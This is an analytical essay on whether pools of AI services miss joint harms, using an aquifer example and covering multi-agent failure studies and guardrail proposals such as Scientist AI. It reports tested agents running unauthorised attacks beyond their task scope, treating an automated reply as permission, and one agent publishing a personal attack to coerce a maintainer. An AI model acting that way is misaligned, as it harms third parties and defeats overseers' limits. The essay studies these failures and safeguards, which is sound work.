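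The components are the services and the institutions that use them. A harmful process could develop among them, unmodelled, in a part of the economy that people have stopped examining, just as a harmful subsystem might develop unnoticed inside a single agent. People would first fail to predict the process and later fail to stop it. The hypothesis is only an analogy until somebody shows which problems correspond. If it is right, dividing an agent into services moves some of its problems into the interactions between services, but a solution found for one design might also work for the other.

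### Can a system do harm without a will?

Drexler had already conceded part of this. He notes that developers can build any mechanism out of stable components, so some arrangements of services could behave in unexpected and harmful ways. He thinks developers will learn to recognise and avoid such arrangements, with help from AI systems that analyse objectives and proposed designs. He adds that this is inherently easier than confining a self-modifying agent that might be working against its keepers.

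The comparison seems right as far as it goes, since the irrigation services are not hiding the water level. But the remedy assumes a developer who can see the whole arrangement. The engineering-design service in Drexler's sketch would have such a developer, but the twelve farms do not, because each farm bought its service separately and nobody submitted the overall arrangement for analysis as a design.

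Drexler calls for further study of linked services that start to behave like an agent. He wants research on how to design stable, reliable and transparent systems, and on what agent-like behaviour would look like if it emerged. He wants both because he sees no sharp boundary between rational pursuit of a goal and reactions that blind evolution has shaped. The design research might help the farms if somebody applied it to all twelve services together. Researchers looking for agent-like behaviour would find nothing wrong, because the services only pump water.

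He comes closer to addressing harm without an agent when he discusses disruptive and addictive applications. One person's service may threaten another's job, business or privacy, and both people may have legitimate interests. AI systems may also please the people they harm, and he thinks the questions this raises may be intractable. These are mostly problems of judgment, and he leaves them to politics, law and economics.

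Drexler's fullest defence concerns Bostrom's list of subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. He grants that a pool of services would tend towards all of them. Software mostly survives by being useful, and security services protect it from tampering. Research makes the next generation of systems more intelligent, competition improves technology, and services acquire resources by offering something of value, or occasionally by theft or fraud. He calls these tendencies tropisms, the biologists' word for the way a plant grows towards light. They arise from local incentives, and no planner has to intend them. He observes that the world economy shows all of them today.

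However, Drexler denies that tropisms amount to a will. Treating an economy or an ecosystem as if it wanted something can be useful, but does not make it an agent. He accuses his opponents of showing that the pool has tendencies, which is easy, and then concluding without justification that it has the properties of a wilful agent. He also considers it circular to argue that the pool would turn itself into an agent to pursue its subgoals better, because only something that already acted like an agent would do that.

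This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the pool must secretly be a unified agent. It does not answer the whole-system consequence gap, because none of that argument's five steps depends on the system having a will. The aquifer runs dry whether or not the irrigation services have a collective goal. If anything, the account of tropisms supports the objection, since a tropism is a steady pressure in one direction that nobody has chosen and nobody is obliged to examine.

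The harm may still be easier to correct because the system has no will of its own. A tax on pumping would lead every service to pump less, and the services as a whole would not try to repeal it, though some of the farmers might. That would be a considerable advantage over a hostile superintelligence. But it helps only after somebody has forecast the harm, and a process can get around an obstacle without planning to, as Critch's example of the restaurant-goers shows. If one country taxes pumping, production may move to another.

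Drexler's comparison with the economy also suggests a different reply, which he does not develop. Economies have never had a component that models the combined effect of everyone's activity. People have mostly managed without one, partly by building partial substitutes such as statistical offices, environmental regulators and courts, often after the damage had begun. So the lack of a complete overview is not enough to support the objection, which also depends on the claim that a pool of AI services would produce harmful joint effects faster than such institutions could notice and respond to them. Critch's story assumes this when regulators struggle to keep track of the companies, but a story cannot show that the claim is true.

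## Do systems of several AI components show this failure more than single agents do?

A pool of services could be worse than today's economy at noticing harm and still be safer than a unified agent. The objection favours the agent only if a single system with a view of the whole would take more care over consequences than the services would. No study seems to have compared the two directly, but there is evidence about each. Testers have caught individual AI agents exceeding their instructions, and other researchers have recorded how groups of language-model agents fail at shared tasks.

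### Foreseeing harm and avoiding it

A unified agent may well predict that an action will cause harm, but whether the prediction changes what it does depends on its goals.

Suppose one agent runs all twelve farms, its goal is to grow as much as possible over thirty years, and the harvest is proportional to the water used. The agent can easily work out that drawing 120 units a year will empty the reserve in ten years. It will still do so, because ten years at 120 units and twenty at 100 provide 3,200 units of water, whereas thirty years at 100 provide only 3,000, and water left in the ground at the end adds nothing to the harvest. The twelve separate services drained the aquifer because none of them had the total, but this agent drains it even with the total. If a village's wells depend on the reserve, they are safe only if the agent's goal gives them enough weight.

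The agent may not even predict what happens to the village. It has a reason to model whatever affects its success, such as villagers who might sabotage the pumps. Effects that have no bearing on its success are off-task for the agent, just as they would be for a small service, and the argument about efficient training applies to both. So a unified agent should be better than a pool of services at foreseeing the joint effects of its actions where these matter to its goal, but this advantage doesn't mean it will take care to avoid harm.

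### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The agents that testers have studied are the closest available examples to Drexler's unified agents, because each planned over many steps and kept a single record of what it had done. They are not unified agents in his sense, because each had a task with an end point.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published one such test on 28 September 2026. AISI gave OpenAI's models a simulated security task and counted how often they completed an attack on software outside the task's scope. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. AISI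 had switched off the filters OpenAI designed to block such activity.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when its written reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Asking suggests that the model saw the attack as needing approval, so ignorance alone doesn't fully explain its behaviour. However, AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have behaved differently because it spotted signs of a simulation. If it believed that nobody was there to be hurt, the test is weaker evidence of its regard for victims.

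In an earlier exercise, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors", so they are not independent cases. The attempts failed. In the most serious one, an open-source project's maintainer noticed malicious code and refused to accept it. The programmer Simon Willison found the behaviour entirely unsurprising, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters.

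One Mythos agent's reasoning is more revealing than the counts. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent judged that the website it was using was probably real, yet it appears to have concluded that the developers there were part of the test. It had the relevant fact but drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because that conclusion was convenient.

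Sometimes the agent misunderstood its situation from the start. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. An agent can cause harm this way without disregarding anyone, and a better overview might have prevented these incidents.

By contrast, an autonomous agent may have foreseen the harm it caused in a case that Anthropic (2026) cites as a real-world warning. After a volunteer rejected the agent's contribution to a software library, the agent published a personal attack on him. According to Anthropic, the agent did this to make him reverse the decision. If so, its plan depended on predicting the harm, because coercion works by being unpleasant.

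Asking the models afterwards does little to separate the two explanations. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat in cyber tests, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. They often called it allowed, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

OpenAI's own tests rank its models in the opposite order. In OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly less likely to take destructive actions in realistic workplace settings. In another comparison, which Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The two sets of results may be compatible, because AISI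 drew on previous incidents to look for a known type of failure, while OpenAI's coding simulation covered more ordinary work. A model could do better on average and worse under particular conditions. In that case, neither 29.2 per cent nor zero is a general rate at which single agents ignore limits.

OpenAI has since produced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, though the test measured its ability rather than its restraint.

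The tests show that an agent can have much of the relevant information and still cause harm. They don't show that single agents are worse than pools, because no test included a pool doing the same work. The label "single" is also imprecise, since one Mythos agent left instructions for coordinating with other agents on the same test, and many agents took part in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The results also pose a problem for Drexler, because by his definition a system with a set security task is closer to a service than to a unified agent, and the task did not keep it within bounds.

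### What language models changed

Drexler's 2019 report did not discuss general-purpose models of this kind. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI progress, argued in 2023 that this was its crucial omission. The report had given him the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, using as little computing as the task allowed. In practice, developers train a foundation model, a large model that learns from very broad data, and then adapt it to particular tasks at relatively low cost.

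Suppose, as Barnett does, that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Ten tasks would cost $10 trillion, and companies would work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion, so once the first service exists, the others can follow quickly. Barnett grants that how sudden the change would be is debatable. If he is broadly right, though, statistical offices and regulators would have less time to notice what many new services were doing together.

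Foundation models also weaken premise 1, because a service built on such a model starts with plenty of knowledge that its task does not need. Barnett expects some pressure to strip this knowledge out, because general models cost more to run. Developers will want to compress a model after adapting it, and they will want this more for translation than for a job like a chief executive's. If so, broad knowledge may survive mostly in the components that manage others, and disappear from the cheap components that run constantly and do most of the pumping.

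Drexler reviewed his own report in 2023 and acknowledged that language models had diverged far from what he had anticipated. He had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology now translates, summarises and writes code. He still thinks the abstract model fits, because developers adapt general models to focused roles through further training and instructions. He describes the resulting focus as "flawed, but bounded". He conceded that general agents may be more directly accessible than he had thought, and that a model that can imitate many kinds of people could readily act out the worst kind of agent if prompted.

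Drexler's comment on efficiency bears most directly on the objection. He says that language models are under pressure to become smaller and cheaper, as he had predicted, but that their growing abilities increase demand. More copies run, use more resources in total, and have a larger impact on the world, including unintended or unexpected consequences. So each service may become smaller and cheaper while the combined effects of all the services grow, and Drexler does not say who would keep track of those effects.

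A language model's general knowledge doesn't include the facts of a particular case. The irrigation service may be able to explain exactly how too many pumps exhaust an aquifer, but it doesn't know that eleven other services draw 110 units between them, and it couldn't have learned this from its training. With those facts, it could calculate the total demand on the aquifer. In 2019 the pool seemed to lack both the ability to foresee joint effects and the assignment to do so. It now has much of the ability but lacks the data and the assignment, and somebody could supply both without first inventing a new kind of reasoning. A capable service could even ask the others how much they pump, if its developer had given it a reason to ask and they had a reason to answer.

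### How groups of agents lose information

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of several language-model agents dividing a task between them, drawn from seven popular software frameworks. Experts examined 150 of the records and identified 14 types of failure, with high agreement (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between the agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Cemri and colleagues argue, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better models will not remove all of these failures, because even an organisation of sophisticated people can fail catastrophically if its structure is flawed.

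*EAIR* (2026) used an AI auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol to read 100 records from the same seven-framework collection, and the auditor found problems in every framework. Repeatedly, one agent's error, doubt or restriction was lost in the handover, and the next agent treated the matter as an established fact or a completed step. In the aquifer example, a surveyor's note that the refill rate is "probably about 100, not measured" would reach the irrigation planner as "100". The auditor had to cite evidence for each finding, and a program could trace every citation, but this does not guarantee that the findings are correct.

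*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found similar lapses in puzzles that agents had to solve together. In 109 failures, agents moved without confirming the layout with their partners, and in another 64 they stated wrong counts without confirming them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which later agents committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. In another of the paper's cases, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view.

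Such failures can pass unnoticed. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that groups of agents often finish a faulty run without any hard error signal. *MASIF* (2026) counted what it calls implicit failures in 1,828 records from nine combinations of system and benchmark. One system for general research tasks had 383 of them in 165 runs, while a system answering multiple-choice questions had one in 42 runs, so the frequency depends heavily on the system and its task. These counts may be too low, since an AI judge made them and two people who checked 45 of the records found another 21 failures.

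These studies mostly record groups, so they don't establish that groups do worse than single agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. They tested each model as a single agent and in four kinds of team, for 260 combinations in total (one model was unavailable for two benchmarks). They kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same, so that differences would come from how the agents worked together.

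In an independent team, agents work separately and a final component joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, agents debate one another. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns work and checks the results. A hybrid team also has a coordinator but allows some direct communication between agents. The table gives two measures of cost, and then the change in success relative to a single agent on the benchmarks with the most extreme results.

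| Team | Error amplification in the records (single agent = 1) | Extra text processed | Financial analysis | Minecraft planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 58% | +57% | −70.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 263% | +74.5% | −41.5% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 515% | +73.1% | −39.1% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 285% | +80.8% | −50.3% |

Teams of agents did well at financial analysis because they could study revenue, costs and the market separately and combine the results. In the Minecraft task, each step depended on the one before, and teams used their budget discussing work that a single agent could just do. Across all benchmarks the average change was −0.3 per cent, but results varied enormously.

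The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, taken from the text of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent teams failed seventeen times as often as single agents. Independent teams succeeded 37.0 per cent of the time on average and single agents 46.6 per cent, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often (63.0 against 53.4 per cent). That ratio could not have reached 2, because single agents already failed more than half the time. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for the other measures of coordination, error amplification did not significantly predict performance. A coordinator therefore seems to limit errors, but it improves the final result far less than one might expect from the drop from 17.2 to 4.4.

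Kim and colleagues also suggest why a team of agents might lose the overall picture. A single agent keeps everything in one continuous record, whereas a team has to compress what each member knows into messages. They cite earlier work in which agents' understanding of their shared situation overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions. This finding is probably the best evidence that dividing a system into parts makes it harder to keep an overview. They also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of a task. Better models may therefore weaken the commercial reasons for splitting work into services.

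### When components share the same mistakes

A coordinator can catch other agents' errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a bound on how errors add up. If n agents are each equally likely to fail, and one uncaught error ruins the result, the team fails at most n times as often as a single agent. A coordinator that catches a fraction d of the errors lowers that multiple to n(1 − d). The theorem assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that the coordinator's detection rate stays roughly constant.

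Shared foundation models put both assumptions in doubt. If four agents each make a mistake on 10 per cent of problems, and their mistakes are independent, at least one is wrong on about 34 per cent of problems, but all four are wrong on only one in ten thousand. If they all inherit the same blind spot, all four are wrong on the same 10 per cent. Fewer problems then produce a mistake, but the mistakes are much harder to detect because no agent disagrees. A coordinator built on the same model would probably agree too, so d would be lowest for the errors that matter most. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes to make systems reliable through redundancy and consensus, which works much less well when the errors coincide.

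Some evidence supports this worry. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports that large models in groups reach near-total consensus and correct very few errors, while small models remain more independent. It suggests that capable models give more persuasive reasons, so the others are more likely to defer. It is a position paper, and deferring to other models is a different problem from sharing a blind spot with them, although the two would reinforce each other.

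Barnett noted in 2023 that problems in a base model might carry over to services throughout the economy. He thought this was roughly balanced because the few companies making base models are easier to control than thousands of separate developers. A correction to the base model could also reach everyone. Drexler's 2023 review notes that developers can make models differ through training and instructions, though he is discussing how to prevent AI systems from colluding, not shared errors. His scheme of competing proposers and critics would require such differences. It is an empirical question how far they would remove errors learned in the original training.

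Similar models can also create joint effects without any of them making a mistake. Suppose all twelve irrigation services read the same weather forecast and sensibly decide to pump at four in the morning, and the local power line fails. A more varied set of services would have spread the load, even if some of them were slightly worse at their jobs.

### From failed tasks to effects in the world

These studies measure whether agents complete an assigned task, while the whole-system consequence gap concerns what happens when they do. A benchmark that scored the twelve irrigation services on their crops would record twelve successes a year for ten years, but its scores would not reflect the falling water level.

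*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that "fail incompetently", through unreliability, from agents that "fail competently", by effectively pursuing their own goals in ways that together cause a problem. Most of the evidence from Cemri and colleagues onwards concerns incompetent failure. More capable models might reduce incompetent failure but worsen competent failure, since a better irrigation service would drain the aquifer at least as efficiently.

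The newer studies are also less independent than their number suggests. *EAIR* took its 100 records from the collection that Cemri and colleagues assembled, and *MASIF* took 1,048 of its 1,828 from there. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 records from the same collection for one kind of clash between agents that work on shared data at the same time. It found none, and attributes this to the records, which show agents conversing and using tools rather than changing a shared resource. The collection may therefore contain almost no cases like the aquifer, which is a shared resource.

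The task failures are still partly relevant, because doubts and restrictions get lost between the agents in a benchmark team even though they all work for the same person on the same problem. Even experts can find it hard to say afterwards what went wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators had the complete records, but before they discussed the difficult cases, their agreement was only 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on the decisive step, where 1 is perfect. Services belonging to rival firms would have different clients and no common record, so they would probably do worse. But they might exchange finished products with clear specifications more often than half-finished reasoning, and so lose less information.

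Older engineering research is more directly relevant to the gap. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws on it to argue that checks on each component cannot replace checks on the whole system. Machine-learning systems can form hidden feedback loops with their surroundings, a prediction can change the data that later predictions rely on, and automatic controllers can together cause an accident even when each works as designed. This research supports the claim that competent components can fail jointly, but it does not compare such systems with single agents either.

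A direct comparison would be fairly easy to set up in a simulation, with one agent running all twelve farms in the first version and twelve agents running one farm each in the second. The experimenter would tell the agents to aim for a good harvest, without mentioning the reserve, and would record the water level along with the crops. The single agent might do better only because it has all twelve meter readings, so a third version should give those readings to each of the twelve agents. If they then pumped as carefully as the single agent, sharing the data would solve the problem without unifying the agents.

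## Can a service that only forecasts consequences supply the missing view?

One possible repair is to share all twelve meter readings with every irrigation service. Another is to give them to a single additional service, a consequence forecaster, whose only task is to estimate the effects of proposed actions. It would not own pumps or grow crops. It would take in proposals and return probabilities, so it seems to qualify as a bounded service in Drexler's sense. Commissioning it would make premise 4 false.

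In this repair, each service first submits a plan, such as drawing 10 units of water a year. The forecaster then estimates how likely the plans are, taken together, to cause a specified harm, such as the village wells running dry within thirty years. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a fixed rule blocks the whole set of plans until the services submit something else.

The aquifer is easy to model with the right figures, but nobody may have measured the refill rate, and the services may belong to rival firms. Researchers have worked out how to forecast and block under uncertainty, though mostly to restrain a powerful agent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of all the main papers, so they are closer to one line of work than to independent support for the idea.

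### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against both and produces a proof, or at least an upper bound on the probability of failure. For the farms, the world model would be an equation for the water level, and the specification might be that the reserve never shrinks. The proof would be the arithmetic showing that the quota of 8 units keeps total pumping below the refill.

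Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and to overestimate them where it cannot be exact. This clearly includes joint effects, so the definition requires very nearly the view that the pool lacks. But the specification determines which effects are relevant, so if it doesn't mention the village wells, the model can leave them out and the guarantee still holds.

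Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics rank above those. They doubt that engineers could write an accurate enough model of the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem by hand, so machine learning would have to produce it. People are especially hard to model. One suggestion is to list what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and have the verifier check every possibility. The verifier would then confirm that the reserve survives whether or not a thirteenth farmer joins. This is cautious, but if the list allows any number of new farmers, no quota will pass verification.

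Under this framework, checks on single services can also be enough in some cases. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend breaking the requirement on the whole system into smaller requirements on its components to keep proofs manageable. The quota is one such requirement, and an inspector can check it one service at a time once someone has done the sum for all twelve. A thirteenth farm would invalidate the proof, so they also want monitors for signs that the world model has become inaccurate. A trustworthy backup must be ready too, because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, are not safe to switch off.

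One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that passes the check should meet the specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of 0.1 per cent a day, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent after a thousand days, so the guarantee is still valid but much less useful.

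They also argue that AI systems can threaten humanity only if they can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This argument is reasonable for a scheming agent but does not apply to the pool, where the aquifer runs dry without anybody having planned or predicted it. If a harm needs no planner, its occurrence is not evidence that anyone could have modelled it in advance.

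The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has funded work on these ideas through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It had planned a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning abilities that a general-purpose workflow would need, but stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that it would more likely than not have chosen no team, and that it expected many of the abilities to arrive soon without its help. It has put the effort into its software tools instead, and expects to apply them first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of the programme she now directs, replaces the version of early 2024. Starting with software and chips seems sensible because engineers already write formal specifications for both, but it leaves the modelling of economies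 and ecosystems for later.

### A bound on the chance of harm

A verifier also needs a rule for when several world models fit the evidence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can be falsely reassuring if the right member is in the minority. Always following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but a single implausible theory could then block everything. They propose following the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

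In symbols, let τ₁, τ₂, … be the theories, τ* the true one, D the observations so far, x a proposed action with its circumstances, and H = 1 the event that harm occurs. Every theory has a prior probability P(τ), and the observations turn this into a posterior probability P(τ | D). Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Call the theories that remain S. If α < δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every x,

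P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ max over τ in S of P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

The true risk is therefore no greater than the highest risk under any plausible theory. A guardrail, a mechanism that checks a proposal before it takes effect, blocks x if this upper bound exceeds some threshold C.

Imagine that nobody has measured the refill rate, and that there are three theories about what the twelve services would do to the wells:

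| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the wells run dry |
|---|---|---|
| High refill | 90% | 1% |
| Medium refill | 9% | 30% |
| Low refill | 1% | 95% |

The ordinary weighted average is 4.6 per cent, so a guardrail with a threshold of 10 per cent would allow the pumping. With α = 0.05, the two most probable theories remain, the bound is 30 per cent, and the guardrail blocks the pumping. With α = 0.005, all three remain and the bound rises to 95 per cent. The higher bound is more cautious but also more likely to hold. If each theory began with a prior of one third, the probability that the bound holds is about 85 per cent with α = 0.05 and about 98.5 per cent with α = 0.005.

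A weaker version of the bound avoids ranking the theories, but it divides the estimate by δP(τ*). If the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand and δ is 0.05, this multiplies the estimate by 20,000, which usually puts the bound above 100 per cent and makes it useless. A simpler version applies if the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution. After enough observations, we only need to consult the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm (the medium one in the table). But Bengio and colleagues call this sampling condition unrealistic, and a pool that keeps adding services would violate it.

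All these versions need the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. If every theory on the list gives each farm its own reservoir, none represents the shared aquifer, so the bound guarantees nothing and the whole-system consequence gap returns. Bengio and colleagues hope to relax the requirement with partial theories, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong, but they list this as an open problem.

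They also tested the method in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options to earn a high reward, but if a reward exceeds a set limit, everything explodes and the episode ends. The limit represents conflicts between safety and what the user wants, such as profit. Over 10,000 episodes, a very small α made the guardrail reject almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. An α close to 1 led to frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the guardrail did slightly better or slightly worse than one that used the ordinary average. The guarantee is a theoretical advance, but in this test the method did not clearly outperform the ordinary average at a useful level of caution.

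### Scientist AI

The bound needs a machine that can estimate all these probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Its developers would train it on a fixed body of data and never reward it for what happens after it answers. It would keep no memory of earlier questions. Bengio and colleagues intend these restrictions to prevent it from acquiring goals.

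As a guardrail, Scientist AI would work out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that another system's proposal violates at least one of them, and reject the proposal if that probability is too high. In the village, for example, "do no harm to the water supply" might forbid any lasting fall in the water table, or only a fall that leaves a well dry. A proposal that is safe under one reading and dangerous under the other would probably be rejected. Bengio and colleagues include narrow systems such as self-driving cars among those it could check for long-term harm. They would start with adapted language models, which they admit are not perfectly reliable, and later replace them with a system trained from scratch.

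*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory further by rewriting the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". A farmer's statement that there is plenty of water would enter the data as something the farmer claimed, and the predictor would try to explain why he claimed it. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous even with its guardrail in place. The main argument is that such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards this.

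That result concerns hidden goals, but the whole-system consequence gap can arise without them. Bengio and colleagues exclude from it any harm caused by mistakes due to too little data or computing. They also measure safety against what an ideal reasoner would believe given the available data, which may differ from the truth. A predictor with no records from the aquifer could satisfy the theorem and still approve all twelve pumps.

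Much of the system also remains to be built. The paper sets requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished procedure. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a release from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result as a mathematical framework. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada has committed 150 million Canadian dollars to the work and Germany 100 million euros, partly to develop ways of overseeing AI agents.

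### One action or the whole pool

Mathematically, x could be a complete list of what a thousand services intend to do. But in the 2024 paper's example, x is one state of the world and one action, and the guardrail in the 2025 proposal filters each action separately. Whether checking one action at a time covers joint effects depends on the order in which the proposed actions arrive.

If the irrigation services apply one at a time and the forecaster has data on all existing pumps, the check works rather well. The first ten services pass and the check blocks the eleventh, provided the forecast extends far enough to show the reserve running out. The check works the same way for the hospital records, where it blocks the third publisher. Refusing whoever comes last may be unfair, but it prevents the harm.

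If all twelve apply on the same morning, the forecaster may assess each proposal as if nobody were using the aquifer yet, and all twelve would pass. Scientist AI would be prone to this mistake because it keeps no memory between questions, so it would consider the other eleven proposals only if somebody included them in the question. Some other component therefore has to keep a register of what every service is doing and plans to do. Competing firms would have to contribute to it, and the predictor's honesty would not ensure that they do.

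The result also depends on what the guardrail compares. In the 2026 design, it withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with not answering. (The log-odds of an event with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The 1,200 small irrigation services will together almost certainly dry out the wells. If one service raises the probability of this from 99 to 99.001 per cent, it adds only about 0.001 to the log-odds, and any practical threshold would let it through. If the guardrail instead evaluates all 1,200 together, and they raise the probability from 1 to 99 per cent, the increase is about 9.2. A guardrail using the same predictor can therefore approve every part of a plan that it would reject as a whole.

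Small permitted risks also add up. Bengio and colleagues point out that if each of an agent's actions has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is about 93 per cent. When services take many actions, even a strict limit on each one may be too loose. If a million actions each carry an independent one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. Somebody has to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the services.

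At least one project focuses on joint effects. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, which aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. The devices would learn to make decisions locally while working together, because central control of so many would be too complex. A lack of safety guarantees has kept power companies from adopting such methods, and the team plans to write rigorous safety specifications and build test problems. The grid is a favourable case because engineers already know and measure the quantities that must stay within limits, whereas a pool of unrelated services would start without a list of such quantities.

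### Counting combinations

A pool of 1,000 services contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. At one second each, a forecaster would need about six days to check the pairs and a little over five years to check the triples. Checking only pairs would miss the hospital records case, which requires three services. There are about 10³⁰¹ groups of all sizes, so forecasting would be unworkable if it required examining every group.

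On any given day the services propose one set of actions, and the forecaster only has to predict the consequences of that set. Other combinations of services matter if an inspector wants to approve services in advance for use in any company, or to know which services to remove from a dangerous set.

The forecaster can also ignore most of the detail. Scientists describe how a fluid flows without following each molecule, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building world models in layers with different levels of detail. Suppose each of the 1,000 services reports how much it uses of 50 shared resources. The forecaster adds these 50,000 numbers into 50 totals and compares each total with the limit for that resource. It would detect overuse of the aquifer. It would predict the power line failure at four in the morning only if the services reported their electricity use by the hour, since the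 total for the year might be within the limit.

The hospital records don't use anything up, so totals don't help. But the problem becomes almost as easy if we treat each published dataset as a link between two kinds of information, such as diagnosis and time of arrival. A computer can search a thousand such links for a path from a diagnosis to a name in well under a second, without listing any triples.

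So the huge number of combinations is a weak argument against the forecaster. It is harder to choose a description that shows the harm. A privacy leak might appear in a map of datasets and a falling water table in water totals, but neither description would show both. A designer who has thought of both harms can check for them with fairly little effort, but this doesn't help with a harm that nobody has thought of.

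### False alarms

Even an accurate forecaster will raise mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose services propose 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and the forecaster catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

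If people spend five minutes on each alarm, the work requires more than a hundred full-time reviewers, each of whom would see a real case about once every ten working days. They would probably get used to approving flagged actions. If the rule blocks every flagged action automatically, no reviewers are needed, but the pool loses 10,000 harmless actions a day. Losing that many may be well worthwhile to prevent an epidemic but absurd to prevent a late delivery. For half the alarms to be real, the share of harmless actions that are flagged would have to fall from one in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand.

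A second forecaster could check whatever the first one flags. If it is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 100 false alarms a day and nearly all the true ones would remain, so roughly one alarm in eleven would be real. A third such forecaster would leave about one false alarm a day. The later checks add much less if the forecasters share a foundation model, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

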